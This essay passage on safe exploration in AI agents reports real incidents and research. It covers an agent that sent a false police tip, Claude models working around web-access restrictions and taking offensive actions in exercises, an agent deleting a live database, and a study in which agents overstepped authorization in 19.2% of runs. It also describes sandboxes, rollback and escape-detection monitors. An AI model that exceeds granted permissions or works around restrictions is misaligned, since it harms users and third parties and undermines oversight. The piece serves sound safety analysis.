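The tip also shows that a safety reading can arrive long after the action it measures. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model had sent it. The police learned of it on 7 October and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A learner that treated the absence of reported problems as evidence of safety would have counted the run as safe for ten weeks, along with any similar runs during that time.

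The frequency of such behaviour is unknown. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic did not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, and its review is ongoing. The cases show that q is above zero, but nobody can estimate it from them.

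### How often agents overstep

An experiment can measure how often agents exceed their authorization. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 real cases in which an agent had done so for *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, a study from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina. They turned these cases into 286 tasks on simulated services, each with an instruction, completion criteria, and a list of specific actions that the user did not authorize.

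For example, a user asks an agent to suggest which emails to delete, and the agent deletes some itself. Even if they were only advertisements and no harm came of it, Zhang and colleagues count this as overstepping, because the user asked for suggestions. SafeOpt's rule is just as strict. A learner that jumped to setting 8 would have broken it, even though setting 8 happens to be harmless.

The researchers left the forbidden actions technically possible but made every task achievable without them. The agent could also ask a simulated user questions, and this user volunteered nothing and refused anything out of bounds. Four models attempted every task once at each of two levels of reasoning effort in each of three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another model judged the results, and a human who checked 100 runs agreed with 97% of its verdicts on whether the agent had overstepped.

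Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 configurations, so none of them came near SafeOpt's perfect obedience. Some findings narrow down the possible causes:

- **Failure at the task was not the main cause.** Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task.
- **More thinking made almost no difference.** The rate was 19.3% at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort.
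- **Attackers were not necessary.** In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and 17.6% when someone had planted malicious instructions.
- **The prospect of harm did little to restrain them.** In other matched pairs, the rate was 17.9% when the forbidden action would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference small enough to be chance.

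One run comes close to literal unsafe exploration. A user asked an agent to find a sales target, or a similar quarterly figure, in its workspace. The agent searched directories outside the workspace, read a private finance file there and kept going until it ran out of steps.

Every task was based on a case in which some agent had already overstepped, and the researchers added pressures that make overstepping more likely, so the 19.2% is not a rate for everyday use. On the other hand, they counted only the forbidden actions on each task's list, so they could have missed other kinds of overstepping. The tasks also had a five-minute limit. If the same rate applied independently to five tasks in a row, an agent would have a 66% chance of overstepping at least once.

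Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for model, framework, reasoning effort and type of task. This agrees with the theorems about mentors, but it doesn't prove that asking was the cause, because the agents chose when to ask. A model that is careful about limits may both ask more and overstep less. Even 14.0% is still a lot. In the theorems, the agent asks whenever its rule requires it and always follows the mentor's answer, but nothing guarantees that a language model will do either.

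Keeping an agent within its permissions can also reduce how much it gets done. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) presents 648 test cases in which an agent can finish its task by a laborious permitted route or by a shortcut that needs access it was not given. One agent design, which separates planning from execution, took fewer shortcuts but completed a much smaller share of tasks without any violation. An agent that stays within its limits by getting little done resembles the island robot that moved back and forth near its starting point.

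### Accidents and an agent's own aims

Safety researchers had disagreed years earlier about whether an agent's disregard for limits belongs to safe exploration. In a 2019 post, "Safe exploration and corrigibility", Evan Hubinger observed that older algorithms explore by a separate rule, such as taking a random action one time in a hundred. If the policy is safe without that rule, engineers only have to assess how much damage random actions can do. Newer agents learn to explore as part of a single policy, so engineers can no longer assess the policy and its exploration separately.

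Hubinger also argued that a capable agent will explore as a means to whatever goal it has learned so far. Suppose an agent trains on small mazes in which a green arrow marks the exit, and it learns to look for the arrow. In a larger maze, with the arrow and the exit in different places, it may explore skilfully until it finds the arrow, but it has no reason to find out whether people wanted it to reach the exit. Corrigibility, an agent's readiness to let people correct it, matters here because exploration can make the agent more capable without improving its goal.

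Rohin Shah replied that safe exploration, as researchers define it, concerns accidental mistakes. On that view, an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal has a different problem. Hubinger answered in a second post that "accident" is hard to define. It could mean any failure the designers did not intend, which would include failures that come from a wrong goal, or it could mean something the agent did not intend, which makes sense only for an agent that has intentions.

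The recent incidents don't clearly belong on either side. In September, Anthropic assessed an earlier group of cybersecurity incidents and found that the models had never stopped trying to solve the exercises people gave them. They had not hidden what they did, and some had tried to stop the task. These models were not pursuing a secret goal. But when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm.

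Asking whether better information would have changed the outcome helps separate the problems. A rule against submitting forms would probably have prevented the false tip. An agent that works around a restriction has already encountered it, so telling the agent about it again may achieve little. Shah's distinction is therefore the better guide to remedies, since safe Bayesian optimization can reduce only harm caused by ignorance. Hubinger's worry still applies to any claim that an agent explores safely, because δ and q both count towards the total risk.

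### What engineers can restore

The surest way to make an agent stay within its safe set is to remove all other actions. If the agent at PocketOS had held a credential that worked only in staging, it could not have deleted the live database, whatever it misunderstood or intended. Permissions like this limit a software agent to its safe set, as SafeOpt is limited to its own by construction.

Permission settings work less well when the same action is sometimes authorized and sometimes not. An agent that tidies an inbox needs permission to delete emails, but a setting that allows deletion allows it whether the user asked for a deletion or only for advice. Traditional access rules set exact limits, as Zhang and colleagues note, but people give agents authority in ordinary language, which depends on context.

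A sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems, limits the damage regardless of what the agent does inside it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a search through the company's recent internal evaluations. The search found no case in which a model had broken through the boundary of its sandbox tooling to reach outside resources. It did find faulty configurations that models had used, though none of these led to a compromise of outside systems. With a sandbox, safety depends less on the agent's obedience and more on whether engineers have configured the sandbox correctly.

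Sandboxes also make it practical to undo mistakes. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the state of an agent's files and running programs at chosen moments and can restore any saved state. For remote services, which the agent's computer cannot simply copy, the system records a compensating action for each change. For example, before an agent alters a row in a database, the system saves the old values so that it can restore them.

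Restoring only the local files can leave them inconsistent with remote systems. If an agent updates a remote database and writes a report on the changes, deleting the report does not reverse the update. *PLANARIAN* therefore rolls back local files and remote changes together. It also records what the agent tried from each saved point, so the agent doesn't have to repeat a failed attempt. In a platform game, an agent that could retry from saved points scored 15 times as high as one that could not. In administration tasks, the system added only 1% to 3% to the completion time.

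Within those boundaries, engineers have largely restored the resets that SafeOpt assumes, and an agent can reasonably learn by trial and error. But the system can compensate only for remote operations that it supports and that pass through it. If a command reaches a hosting company by another route, the system has no recorded way to compensate for it.

Approval steps bring back the mentor for some of these remaining actions. The simulated user in the authorization study always knew the limits and always answered. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real people may be unavailable, change their minds or tire of confirming requests, and that how an agent frames a request may influence the answer. Approval also doesn't make a deletion safer if the person approving it doesn't know that it includes the backups.

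Automatic monitors are faster than people. Anthropic has built one that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. After the October cases, the company built more tools, which blocked every one of those cases in testing. This is encouraging, but their designers already knew what to look for, and METR had separately questioned how well Anthropic's monitoring would detect a higher risk.

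Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This protects other people's websites, but Rijo reports that some of those tests had used the live internet on purpose, to grade Claude on real-world tasks. Like a clean record in staging, offline tests show only how an agent behaves in a closed environment, while its users run it on the open web.
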